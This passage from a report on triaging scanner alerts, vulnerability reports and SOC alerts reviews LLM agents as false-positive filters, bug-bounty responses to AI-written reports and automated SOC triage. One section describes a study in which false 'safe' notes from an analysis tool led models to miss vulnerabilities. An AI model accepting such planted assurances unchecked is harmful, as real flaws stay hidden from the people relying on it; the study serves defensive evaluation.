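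*SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) is a test closer to a real queue, with 299 real vulnerabilities and 2,438 presumed false alerts in 38 languages. The real vulnerabilities come from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (CVEs). For the false alerts, Feiglin and Dar ran Semgrep on the same projects and kept findings that were of a different type from the known vulnerability and outside any function known to be vulnerable. They assumed that these findings were false, which is probably right for most of them, but an agent that finds a real, unreported flaw among them loses a point. The test also includes known vulnerabilities without requiring that Semgrep would flag them, so they may not resemble the real alerts in a team's queue.

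The table puts the results side by side, with some percentages calculated from the published figures:

| Method | Test material | False alerts removed | Real problems dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined CodeQL queries | All results from ten queries | 16% | 12.5% of known routes |
| Basic prompt, four models | Tencent | 26–52% | 16–38% |
| LLM4PFA, four models | Tencent | 94–98% | 12–25% |
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | OWASP Benchmark | 94% | 22% |
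| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 recent C and C++ alerts | 95% | 4% |
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 alerts from Java projects | 64% | 26% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 50 alerts from Java projects | 93% | 67% |
| Best agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | SASTBENCH | 65% | 42% |

OpenHands is another agent framework, and the last column makes its 93% less impressive. The three SWE-agent rows matter most to a team choosing a filter, because the same agent and model gave very different results on different code. The samples of 50 are small, and all the models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may do better, but a team still has to measure its filter on its own alerts.

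Price is unlikely to determine the choice, since Xiong and Zhang's agents cost between $0.003 and $0.19 per alert and the methods at Tencent cost at most $0.12.

### A second opinion that has seen the first

Tencent has a second person check every alarm that a developer calls false, and a team might give that job to a second model. The value of the model's check depends on how it treats what it has already been told. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a preprint, tested this by giving models C and C++ functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version, along with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, and others were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

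The models handled false alarms well. DeepSeek's chat model correctly classified 67% of repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because it looked for the check after reading the alarm and found it. False assurances lowered its detection of vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%. Its answers contradicted 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao then registered a prediction that seven other models would also follow false assurances more than false alarms, and on average they did. In four of the seven, false assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points.

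This is good news for ordinary triage, where the model receives an alarm and has to check it. But a reason for closing an alert is an assurance that the code is safe, and a second model that reads "`clean_id` rejects anything except digits" may accept the claim without opening `clean_id`. Liu and Gao tested notes from a tool they built themselves and showed each function in isolation, so another model's verdict could have a larger or smaller effect. Even so, a team that wants an independent opinion should give the second model the alert and the code, but not the first verdict or its reasons.

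Telling the model to be sceptical is not a dependable alternative. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions used to develop the idea, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, which could be chance. It worked better to check each claim against the code in a separate call and show the model which claims had failed. In a test planned in advance on new functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection from 54% to 66%. Qwen-Plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

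A team could use such a call to check the reasons for closing an alert, but should not use it to dismiss the alert. When Liu and Gao had the DeepSeek model check individual claims, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones, but it also rejected 45% of the tool's true warnings.

### Five real vulnerabilities among 907 closed alerts

Suppose the shop's scanner produces 1,000 alerts, 50 of them real, and a filter removes 95% of the false alerts while keeping 90% of the real ones. That is better than most of the results above.

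| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Left open | 45 | 48 | 93 |
| Closed | 5 | 902 | 907 |

Precision rises from 5% to 48% (45 ÷ 93), so nearly half the alerts engineers open are now real. Engineers will notice this improvement at once, but they won't notice the five real vulnerabilities among the closed alerts, about one in 181.

The obvious safeguard is to read a random sample of the closed alerts. At ten minutes each, it takes a lot of reading to find even one of the five:

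| Closed alerts read | Chance of finding at least one real vulnerability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 8 hours |
| 100 | 44% | 17 hours |
| 200 | 71% | 33 hours |
| 410 | 95% | 68 hours |

The chance of missing all five in a sample of 100 of the 907 closed alerts is 807/907 × 806/906 × 805/905 × 804/904 × 803/903, or about 56%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would have to read 410 closed alerts as well as the 93 open ones. They would then avoid half of the reading instead of nine-tenths, and might still find only one of the five.

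An audit that finds no real vulnerabilities is also easy to misread. If the shop reads 100 of the 907 closed alerts and all are false, as many as 25 of the 907 could still be real, at 95% confidence. With 25 real ones closed and 45 left open, the filter would have kept only 64% of the real vulnerabilities (45 ÷ 70).

### Which alerts the filter may close

Since a random audit is so weak, most of the protection has to come from limiting what the filter may close. The shop can measure how often the filter dismisses real problems by running it on old alerts that turned out to be real, separately for each type of flaw. Every one of those alerts is a useful test, compared with only one in 181 closed alerts picked at random.

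Based on the OWASP figures, a filter might reasonably close SQL injection alerts but not alerts about hashing, encryption or cookie settings. A fixed rule, such as a list of approved algorithms, or a person would handle those better. To close an alert, the filter should have to name the line that makes the code safe, not just claim that there is "no realistic attack". If the model's run fails, the alert should stay open, as it does in Ameen and colleagues' system.

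The team can also use these limits to decide where to audit. Suppose four of the five missed vulnerabilities are among 200 alerts closed on a judgement about who can reach the code. Reading 100 of those 200 would give the team a 94% chance of finding at least one of the four, compared with 44% for a random 100 from the whole pile. The team should still read some of the rest, in case it is wrong about where the filter fails.

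When the audit finds a real vulnerability, the shop should reopen every alert it closed for the same reason, such as a mistaken reliance on `clean_id`. This is only practical if the team records its reasons in a searchable form.

### When a closed alert should come back

Scanners run repeatedly, so teams record a suppression for each alert they close, which stops the scanner from showing it again. Xiong and Zhang cite earlier research in which 50.8% of suppressions no longer suppressed any warning because the code had changed. An unused suppression may hide a new and real problem that later appears in the same place.

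In the shop, the alert on `export_orders` is closed because `clean_id` accepts only digits. A year later, the company introduces customer numbers with letters, and a developer relaxes `clean_id` to allow any text. The line with the query hasn't changed, so a suppression attached to that line would keep hiding what is now a real SQL injection. A suppression that lists the functions it relies on can expire as soon as one of them changes.

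An expiry date is a useful second safeguard, because the reason for a suppression may depend on something outside the listed functions that later changes, such as a page being open only to staff. The dates should be staggered, because if all 907 suppressions expired on the same day, the team would face its original queue again and would be tempted to renew everything at once. The filter can re-examine expired alerts first, if it isn't given its earlier reasons.

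## Triaging vulnerability reports and setting their priority

Unlike a scanner alert, a vulnerability report comes from someone who expects an answer and may publish the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a long-standing convention that researchers publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Many organisations pay for valid reports through a bug bounty, often run on a platform such as HackerOne.

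### The steps for one report

Suppose a researcher writes to the invented shop: "I changed the customer number in the download link and got someone else's orders." The shop could divide the work like this:

| Step | What software can do | What a person confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Check scope | Match the address against the systems the shop accepts reports on | That an excluded system really is someone else's responsibility |
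| Look for duplicates | Compare the affected code and the effect with earlier reports | That two similar reports describe one flaw |
| Reproduce | Follow the researcher's steps on a copy of the site, with two test accounts | That the result breaks a rule the shop means to enforce |
| Judge severity | Propose a rating from written criteria | The rating and the facts behind it |
| Set priority | Look up known attacks and public exploits | How much the shop depends on the affected system |
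| Assign | Find the owner of the affected files | That the owner has accepted the work |
| Answer the reporter | Draft the reply | Any rejection, payment or publication date |

The security company Trail of Bits says in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that finding duplicates is the easiest step to automate. It says even simple AI tools do this well, especially if they compare the affected lines of code. But the shop's order download had two flaws within a few lines of each other. If a report about the SQL injection is already open, a tool that matches by location could close the report about the missing ownership check as a duplicate, and nobody would add the check. The shop can guard against this by repeating the second researcher's steps after it fixes the first flaw.

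Reproducing a report shows what the software does, but not whether it should do it. If the researcher had used a support account, his steps would work every time without revealing a vulnerability, because support staff are allowed to see every customer's orders.

Severity is harder to automate. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless they have explicit guidance. Project-specific severity criteria and threat models, which describe the attackers and damage a project tries to defend against, helped most. The company says the security documentation of PyCA, a group that maintains Python cryptography libraries, dramatically cut false positives, but it gives no figures.

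### CVSS, EPSS and SSVC

Severity is only one input to priority. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, using fixed questions such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network, needs an account, or can read or change data. Under version 3.1, the shop's ownership flaw scores 6.5 (medium) because anyone with an ordinary account can read confidential data but can't alter it. If the same attacker could also change the data and shut the system down, the score would be 8.8.

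A flaw's published CVSS score is normally the same for a shop with 12 customers as for one with 12 million, because it leaves out the adjustments an organisation can make for its own circumstances. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, don't publish CVSS scores. They use four levels of their own and compare each new flaw with recent ones.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that also maintains CVSS, updates the estimates daily. The estimates are useful because attackers ignore most flaws. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 1% of the CVEs from 2025, according to *AI Finds the Holes*, an engineer's commentary on techtrenches.dev. A team working strictly in order of severity would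 therefore spend most of its time on flaws nobody attacked.

EPSS covers attacks anywhere in the world, so a score of 2% doesn't mean the shop has a 2% chance of being attacked. It also scores only vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier. The ownership flaw exists only in the shop's own code, so it will probably never get a CVE identifier or an EPSS score.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it with CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. CISA's version is a decision tree with four questions and four possible results:

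- **Track:** fix it on the normal update schedule.
- **Track\*:** keep to the normal schedule but watch the vulnerability more closely.
- **Attend:** involve supervisors and fix it sooner than usual.
- **Act:** involve the organisation's leaders and fix it as soon as possible.

### One vulnerability through CISA's tree

Suppose the shop uses OrderPDF, a fictional open-source library, to turn orders into printable documents. According to a new CVE, a specially written gift message makes OrderPDF run the attacker's code on the server. A researcher reports that the shop has the vulnerable version.

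1. **Exploitation: none, public proof of concept, or active?** A model searches CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and public collections of exploits. It finds a working example but no reported attacks, so the answer is "public proof of concept".
2. **Automatable: yes or no?** The question is whether an attacker could reliably script the whole attack. The published example opens an account, places an order with the gift message and requests the document, all without human help. The answer is "yes".
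3. **Technical impact: partial or total?** The attacker's code can take control of the software, so the answer is "total".
4. **Mission and well-being: low, medium or high?** This combines how far the organisation's essential work depends on the software with how much harm an attack could do to the public. The CVE record can't answer it.

The first three answers lead to a branch where the fourth determines the result:

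| Where the shop runs OrderPDF | Mission and well-being | Decision now | Decision once attacks begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration site with invented orders | Low | Track | Attend |
| A warehouse server that supports deliveries | Medium | Track* | Act |
| The server that takes all orders | High | Attend | Act |

A model can look up or draft the first three answers from public material, and since 2024 CISA has published them for many CVEs. For the fourth, it needs an up-to-date inventory of what the shop runs and what would stop working if each system failed. If nobody has written that down, a person has to answer, because a model that guesses could put the order server on the normal update schedule.

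The first answer can also depend on local knowledge, because the shop's own logs may show an attack that isn't in any public catalogue. This answer can change overnight, so the lookup is worth repeating every day. When it changes to "active", the warehouse server moves from Track* to Act, even if nothing at the shop has changed.

### Patch the Planet

In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits started a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software, where many projects depend on a few volunteers. Trail of Bits' engineers used OpenAI's models to look for flaws and checked every security issue before a project's maintainers saw it. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers reproduced the evidence, compared the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity.

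One of their pipelines takes a past CVE, extracts the underlying mistake and searches other code for it. Judging agents check each candidate twice for false positives, and the candidate then goes through a duplicate check and a final reporting gate. The strongest candidates go to an engineer for manual confirmation.

In its first week the programme covered 19 projects. Trail of Bits counted hundreds of bugs, 64 pull requests (37 merged) and 51 public issues (19 closed with a fix). The pull requests included new tests, features and build improvements, so these are not counts of vulnerabilities. Neither organisation says how many candidates the engineers rejected, so the figures don't show how accurate the models were or how much work the checking took. OpenAI does say that the models produced many false positives.

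Maintainers can respond quickly when reports are well prepared. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving a group of private reports.

### Anthropic's count from candidate to patch

Anthropic has used its Claude models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results, which stood as follows on 2 November:

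| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported without an independent check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but they reviewed only 17% of the candidates and prioritised the most severe, so the rate may be lower for the rest. A finding counted as valid if the bug existed, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers were unlikely to fix it. This is an easier test than whether a maintainer needed the report.

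The models were less reliable at judging severity. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They rejected 165 as invalid and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. The other 493 were real but less serious, so the model overrated severity about three times as often as it reported a bug that didn't exist.

Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings by November, or 12%. In May, Anthropic explained a similarly low share partly by the 90-day window, which had only just begun for most reports. The window can't fully explain the November figure, because Anthropic had sent at least 1,129 reports by 22 May, and more than five months later maintainers had patched only 629 in total. Some of the gap may come from false positives among the unchecked reports and from fixes that Anthropic hasn't detected.

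Limited capacity is the more likely reason for most of it. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of time, and some asked it to slow down. The reviewers are a bottleneck too, since about 4,100 findings they judged valid had not gone to maintainers through the reviewed route. The number of findings sent without an independent check has almost tripled since May. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports, but they then have to do the checking that the security firms would otherwise have done.

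### How 8,827 detections became 434

The security company Theori had AI coding agents build 27 small applications and rewrite one large one, then scanned all 28 with its own product, Xint. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports 8,827 raw detections. Xint merged duplicates into 513 distinct findings, and a verification step reduced those to 434.

Removing duplicates accounted for 99% of the reduction (8,314 of 8,393 detections). This supports Trail of Bits' view that automating deduplication removes most of the noise. But all the duplicates came from one scanner and shared its format. Reports from different people would be harder to match because each person would describe the flaw differently.

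Theori's account of how it verified its findings is inconsistent. The methodology says researchers built proofs of concept for 85% of the distinct findings and dropped the rest, and Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* repeats this. But the study's caveats say that the 434 findings are "not exploit-proven" and that the verdicts rest on evidence in the code, without live exploits. They also say that verification removed about 4% of findings from each group of applications, but the published counts show a drop of 25% for the small ones (260 to 196) and 6% for the large one (253 to 238). The 434 are therefore best treated as findings that Theori, which sells the scanner, checked a second time and kept.

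The largest group, 93 of the 434, concerned requests that could exhaust a server's resources. CVSS rated most of these high, but Theori warns that an attack would usually also require other conditions, such as a large amount of stored data. Ranking by severity score alone would put many of them too high in the queue.

### How curl changed its rules

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, has described on his blog how AI-written reports affected the project. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimates that each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight worthless reports had arrived in the previous week.

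curl first responded by asking reporters whether they had used AI and banning anyone who submitted what the team considered AI slop. Willison (2025) reproduces the announcement, in which Stenberg said curl had yet to receive a valid report made with AI help. The rule worked for three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. After that, people stopped admitting to AI use, and banned users could open a new account the next day. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

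By April, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI, but worthless ones were no longer a problem. The share that turned out to be vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, at least as high as before AI-written reports became common. Payments ended and much better models came out in the same weeks, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated in curl's case.

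Good reports take time too, and in July curl accepted none except from customers with paid support contracts. The project can assign CVE identifiers to its own flaws, so the rules require it to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg decided to take the risk. daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that nobody had to make an emergency assignment and that the maintainers came back rested. One quiet month doesn't show that such a pause is safe. On 15 September, curl received a report of a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, but the same report would have waited a month if it had arrived at the start of July.

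The latest rule, dated 26 October, requires reporters to file flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, while high and critical ones stay private, as daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high. The maintainers hope that outsiders will help assess and fix the flaws, and accept that attackers will have slightly longer to use the minor ones. The reporter's own estimate of severity decides whether a flaw becomes public at once. Stenberg thinks there is little risk of a serious flaw being made public this way because reporters almost never understate severity, which fits the overrating that Anthropic and Trail of Bits found.

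The first large test came on 5 November, when an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se, reports that the curl team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. The patch suggested for that last one would have introduced the flaw the report warned about.

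Of the 45 reports in the batch, 41 (91%) described real bugs, but only 5 (11%) described vulnerabilities. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity flaws. Even so, the same reports could look excellent on a dashboard that counts real bugs and poor to the volunteers who assess them. But curl can't ignore the service, which also found the serious flaw reported in September.

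### Bounties that closed, filtered or charged

Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. It still takes reports about the software supply chain and some about its cloud products (Tom's Hardware, *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, 2026). The company blamed automated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in early 2027 (ITPro, *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions*, 2026). Worthless reports had thus not disappeared everywhere by autumn, even if curl no longer received many. GitHub kept its bounty but split it into a public and a private scheme (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026).

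The platforms that run bounties for other companies have mostly added filters. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, describes several:

- HackerOne, where reports rose by 22% in one quarter, now verifies reporters' identities, lets AI agents close clear cases of spam and duplication, and gives customers more control over how many reports they receive.
- Immunefi can warn a researcher about a likely duplicate before he submits it.
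- HackenProof uses AI to triage 70% of reports with no human involvement and wants to reach 85% by the end of 2026.

HackenProof receives about 6,100 reports a month, and its system automatically decides some 4,300 of them, or 70%. That figure doesn't measure how many valid reports the system rejects. Researchers can complain when their reports are rejected, which gives the platform a source of corrections that doesn't exist for closed scanner alerts.

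Since October, the developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, have required researchers who want a bounty to destroy one unit of the currency for each report, even if it proves to be a duplicate. If that unit is worth $100 and the average reward is $5,000, submitting a report is worthwhile only if the chance of a reward exceeds 2%, which makes thousands of automated guesses a bad investment. But the fee also penalises an honest researcher whose finding duplicates a private report he could not have seen.

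### Whether to require a working proof

A receiver could instead refuse any report without an executable proof, meaning a script or program that triggers the flaw. A proof can settle an argument quickly, as the test run did for the supposed OpenSSL flaw. Developers can also turn it into a test for the fix. In his guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for a proof because maintainers otherwise have to write one themselves.

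Requiring a proof would remove less work than it seems to. All 45 reports in the batch came with reproducers, but curl's maintainers judged that 40 of them weren't vulnerabilities. A proof shows that something happens, but maintainers still have to decide whether it matters. Stenberg also says that producing a proof, once the hardest part of a report, now takes "just a prompt or two". The requirement would therefore do little to stop people who submit reports in bulk with AI, and it would be hardest on people who notice a flaw but don't have such tools.

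A strict rule requiring proof would also turn away real flaws. Some depend on timing and appear once in thousands of attempts. For others, such as weak password hashing, a demonstration may add little to what the code already shows. A researcher may also have to break the law or harm someone to obtain proof. For example, the only way to demonstrate the shop's ownership flaw on the live site may be to download a stranger's orders. When OpenAI used a model to examine the Linux kernel, the model flagged hundreds of potential issues and automatically produced working proofs for 32. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the others were real, but a strict rule would have excluded all of them.

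An intermediate rule is to assess reports with a working proof first and give the rest a short look. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, 16 of them real, which is about curl's rate. Twelve of the real reports and 34 of the others have a working proof. A full assessment takes 1.5 hours, the lower end of curl's estimate, and a short look takes ten minutes. Suppose also that the short looks lead to full assessments of 12 more reports, including three of the four real ones without a proof.

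| Rule | Hours of work | Real vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Assess every report fully | 150 | 16 |
| Refuse reports without a proof | 69 | 12 |
| Proofs first, short look at the rest | 96 | 15 |

The short look takes 27 more hours than the strict rule and finds three more vulnerabilities. That would be worthwhile for a company that holds customer data. However, some of curl's maintainers may have only three hours a week for the project, and one of them would need nine weeks to do the extra 27 hours of work.

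## Triaging alerts from running systems

An alert from a running system may mean that an attack is already under way, whereas a vulnerability report describes an attack that could happen. These alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches a company's networks, computers and user accounts. Many companies hire an outside firm to run their SOC around the clock.

### From detection rule to closed case

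Detection rules search incoming logs for suspicious patterns, such as a login from a country new to the user's account, and raise an alert for each match. Most matches are harmless. The user may be on holiday, but the analyst has to check the account's other activity to find out.

First-line analysts can close an alert, in which case it may never be reviewed again. Otherwise, they escalate it to more experienced colleagues, who investigate further and contain the threat, for example by blocking a stolen account.

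For common types of alert, the team writes a playbook, a procedure that lists the evidence to collect, the questions to answer, the actions to take and who must authorise them.

### What analysts asked GPT-4

Analysts can use a language model without handing over any part of the playbook. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In most of them, the analysts asked the model to explain technical material, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve a piece of writing. They kept the important decisions for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, says in its summary, *AI cybersecurity study*, that the analysts preferred to receive evidence and context.

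The study's set-up partly explains this preference. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it couldn't have checked, for example, whether a user was on holiday. The analysts were also volunteers, and a few of them sent a large share of the queries. For these reasons, the study is weak evidence about how analysts would treat an agent that can search the logs itself.

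### Three ways to run a playbook

A fixed script, a trained classifier and an agent would handle the login from a new country differently:

| Method | How it decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Closes the alert if the travel calendar lists that country, and otherwise escalates | Escalates every unlisted trip |
| Trained classifier | Closes the alert if analysts seldom investigated similar ones | Repeats the analysts' mistakes |
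| Agent | Chooses its own searches, such as the user's other logins that day | May stop before it has looked in the right place |

Google Cloud argues that predefined playbooks are inherently limited against new kinds of attack, and it sells a way to add agents to them. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that, in Google's design for containment, agents gather and weigh the evidence while deterministic playbooks keep high-impact actions under an analyst's control. This division is sensible because an agent's permissions should stay the same even though its verdict may vary between runs.

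### One reported message

Suppose an employee of the invented shop reports an email that asks her to renew her password for the delivery portal. An automated playbook could proceed like this:

| Step | What happens | May the system act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | It opens the link in an isolated browser and finds 40 recipients | Yes |
| Decide | The link leads to a copy of the shop's login page on a domain registered yesterday, so the verdict is phishing | Yes, if it can cite evidence like this |
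| Quarantine | It moves all 40 copies out of the recipients' inboxes | Yes, because it can put them back |
| Look for victims | The payroll clerk visited the page, and 12 minutes later somebody logged in to his account from abroad | Yes |
| End sessions | It logs the account out everywhere and demands a second proof of identity | Yes, for ordinary accounts |
| Disable the account | The clerk can't work until somebody restores it | No, the analyst on duty decides |
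| Isolate the payroll server | Nobody can use payroll | No, the analyst needs the agreement of the server's owner |

If the message had looked harmless, the system would still have needed evidence that it was safe before closing the case, such as confirmation that the IT department had sent it. A dead link isn't such evidence, because attackers take their pages down.

The analyst who decides about the account should receive the log entries along with any summary. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors.

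### When to contain a threat without asking

As with an agent that may block or merge code, the system's authority should depend on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. Whether an administrator can undo the action is a poor guide to that harm. Restoring the clerk's account takes seconds, but if he was about to run the monthly payroll, everyone gets paid late. Deleting the email or wiping a computer is worse, because it also destroys evidence.

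Waiting for an analyst also has a cost. Suppose isolating the payroll server by mistake costs $10,000, and a real attacker would do another $2,000 of damage in the 15 minutes an analyst takes to respond. Isolating the server at once is worthwhile only if the probability of a real attack exceeds 83% (10,000 ÷ 12,000). If nobody is available until morning and the attacker could do $50,000 of damage by then, the threshold falls to 17% (10,000 ÷ 60,000). The team could therefore reasonably give the same system more authority at night. They would have to estimate the probability of a real attack from how often similar verdicts proved right.

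Speed is the main argument for automatic containment. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google's M-Trends 2026 report found that the time between a break-in and the handover of access to a second group of attackers fell from eight hours to 22 seconds in three years, too little time for any analyst to respond. Automatically ending a session carries little risk, so it is a better first response than isolating a server.

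### How Sophos learns from its analysts

The security company Sophos runs a SOC for many customers. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a classifier that predicts whether its analysts would investigate an alert. It isn't a language model, and its main inputs are counts of what analysts did with similar alerts:

- how often they investigated alerts of the same category over the last one, seven and 30 days, both for this customer and for all customers
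- how often they investigated alerts about the same user, machine or program
- how long ago this category last appeared.

The model turns these inputs into a probability, and AACT closes the alert if the probability is below a threshold. The customer's history has the most influence. If a customer runs a noisy network scanner and its analysts always ignore the resulting alerts, AACT learns to close those alerts for that customer but not for others. The counts include new decisions within five minutes, so the model can adapt without retraining.

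Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Sophos estimates a false negative rate of 1.36%, which it says is less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week.

The number of alerts that AACT wrongly closed depends on what the 1.36% is a share of. A false negative rate is normally a share of the alerts that deserved an investigation. Analysts investigated 13.5% of the alerts in the original training data, and if that share held for the 3.1 million alerts, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700. But Sophos took the estimate from a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed. If 1.36% is the share of closed alerts that should have stayed open, the total is about 26,000.

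Most of these mistakes did little harm, because the same attack usually raised other alerts that AACT forwarded. Turcotte and colleagues report two exceptions, both discovered later.

### When past decisions count as the truth

Both exceptions came from alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly. AACT treats an analyst's decision as correct, so one person's mistake can affect every similar alert that follows. Sophos says customers usually report such mistakes and that it has corrected most of them by the time it retrains the model. The recent counts are more exposed to these mistakes because AACT uses them within minutes.

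Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to decisions that several analysts agree on. That would reduce individual mistakes, but it wouldn't help if all the analysts follow the same faulty playbook.

The measured error rate has the same weakness. Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed, and counts an error when they disagree with the closure. If an analyst also overlooks a real attack, the closure counts as correct. The 1.36% therefore measures disagreement with analysts, and the share of real threats missed could be higher. A team can get a more independent measure by staging attacks and checking which of the resulting alerts its system closes.

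Automatic closure can also keep analysts from finding the system's mistakes. Suppose the shop's sales team travels constantly, and analysts close 200 alerts about foreign logins in a month. The system learns to close these alerts on its own. If a thief then logs in from abroad with a salesman's password, the system closes that alert too. No analyst sees it, so the system gets no correction to learn from.

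This could become permanent because AACT sets a category's investigation rate to zero when it has no recent analyst decisions, the same value it gives a category that analysts reviewed and never investigated. Sophos's sample prevents this by continually supplying new human decisions. Sophos also leaves automatically closed alerts out of the training data.

The sample includes every category equally so that rare ones aren't missed. This is good for learning but makes the overall error rate harder to estimate. Suppose a system closes 90,000 alerts of a common type, of which 0.1% are real threats, and 10,000 of a rare type, of which 5% are. A sample with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 2.55%, although the true rate is 0.59%. To correct for this, the team has to weight each type by its volume, and the paper doesn't mention whether Sophos does.

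A sample is also useful only if the logs still exist. If the shop deletes logs after 30 days and discovers a fraud after 60, it can't find out whether the alert it closed was the first sign.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent closes reported emails that it classifies as harmless, so analysts see only the ones it classifies as malicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's own test of the agent, which randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to work with or without it and had each judge 25 emails. With the agent, analysts correctly identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. More than four-fifths of the gain came from not having to read the emails that the agent would have closed.

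The 6.5 figure depends on the agent making no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in the trial's collection, but only 11 of those were malicious, so its true recall could be as low as 74%. In Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples, precision and recall were both close to 80%. If accuracy is assumed to be 80% and the share of malicious emails higher, the gain is 3.1 times.

At 80% recall, the agent closes a fifth of the malicious emails without an analyst seeing them. Out of 1,000 reported emails with the trial's share of malicious ones, 118 would be malicious. The agent would pass 94 of these to analysts, along with 24 non-malicious emails, and close the other 882 emails, including 24 malicious ones.

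To test whether analysts would catch malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, Bono planted some with a false "not malicious" verdict. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of them, while those working without the agent missed 17%. Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent would close has little benefit. But the lower miss rate without the agent suggests a better check: putting some closed emails back in the queue without the verdict. Analysts would then probably catch most of the malicious ones.

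Microsoft summarises the trial in its marketing as "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", leaving out that the figure is per minute of analyst time. The share of malicious emails found rose only from 79% to 88%, even with an agent that made no mistakes. In a later announcement, Microsoft (2026) says the agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month, but this figure doesn't cover missed emails. The same agent now also handles some alerts about user accounts and cloud systems, in preview, but the phishing trial can't show how well it handles them.

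Google's Triage and Investigation agent processed over 5 million alerts in a year, and Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* says the agent reduces a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. These published figures describe volume and speed but don't measure how often the agent's verdicts are right.

### A benchmark with recorded attacks

An independent test should use alerts whose true cause is known. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, ALERT-BENCH, built from recordings of a simulated company network under attack. The team is mainly academic, with one co-author at Google. A system receives one alert, searches the surrounding logs and decides whether to close or escalate it. The main sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks.

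The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest worked best. It ran up to three searches and then decided, but still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst closed 70.2%. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

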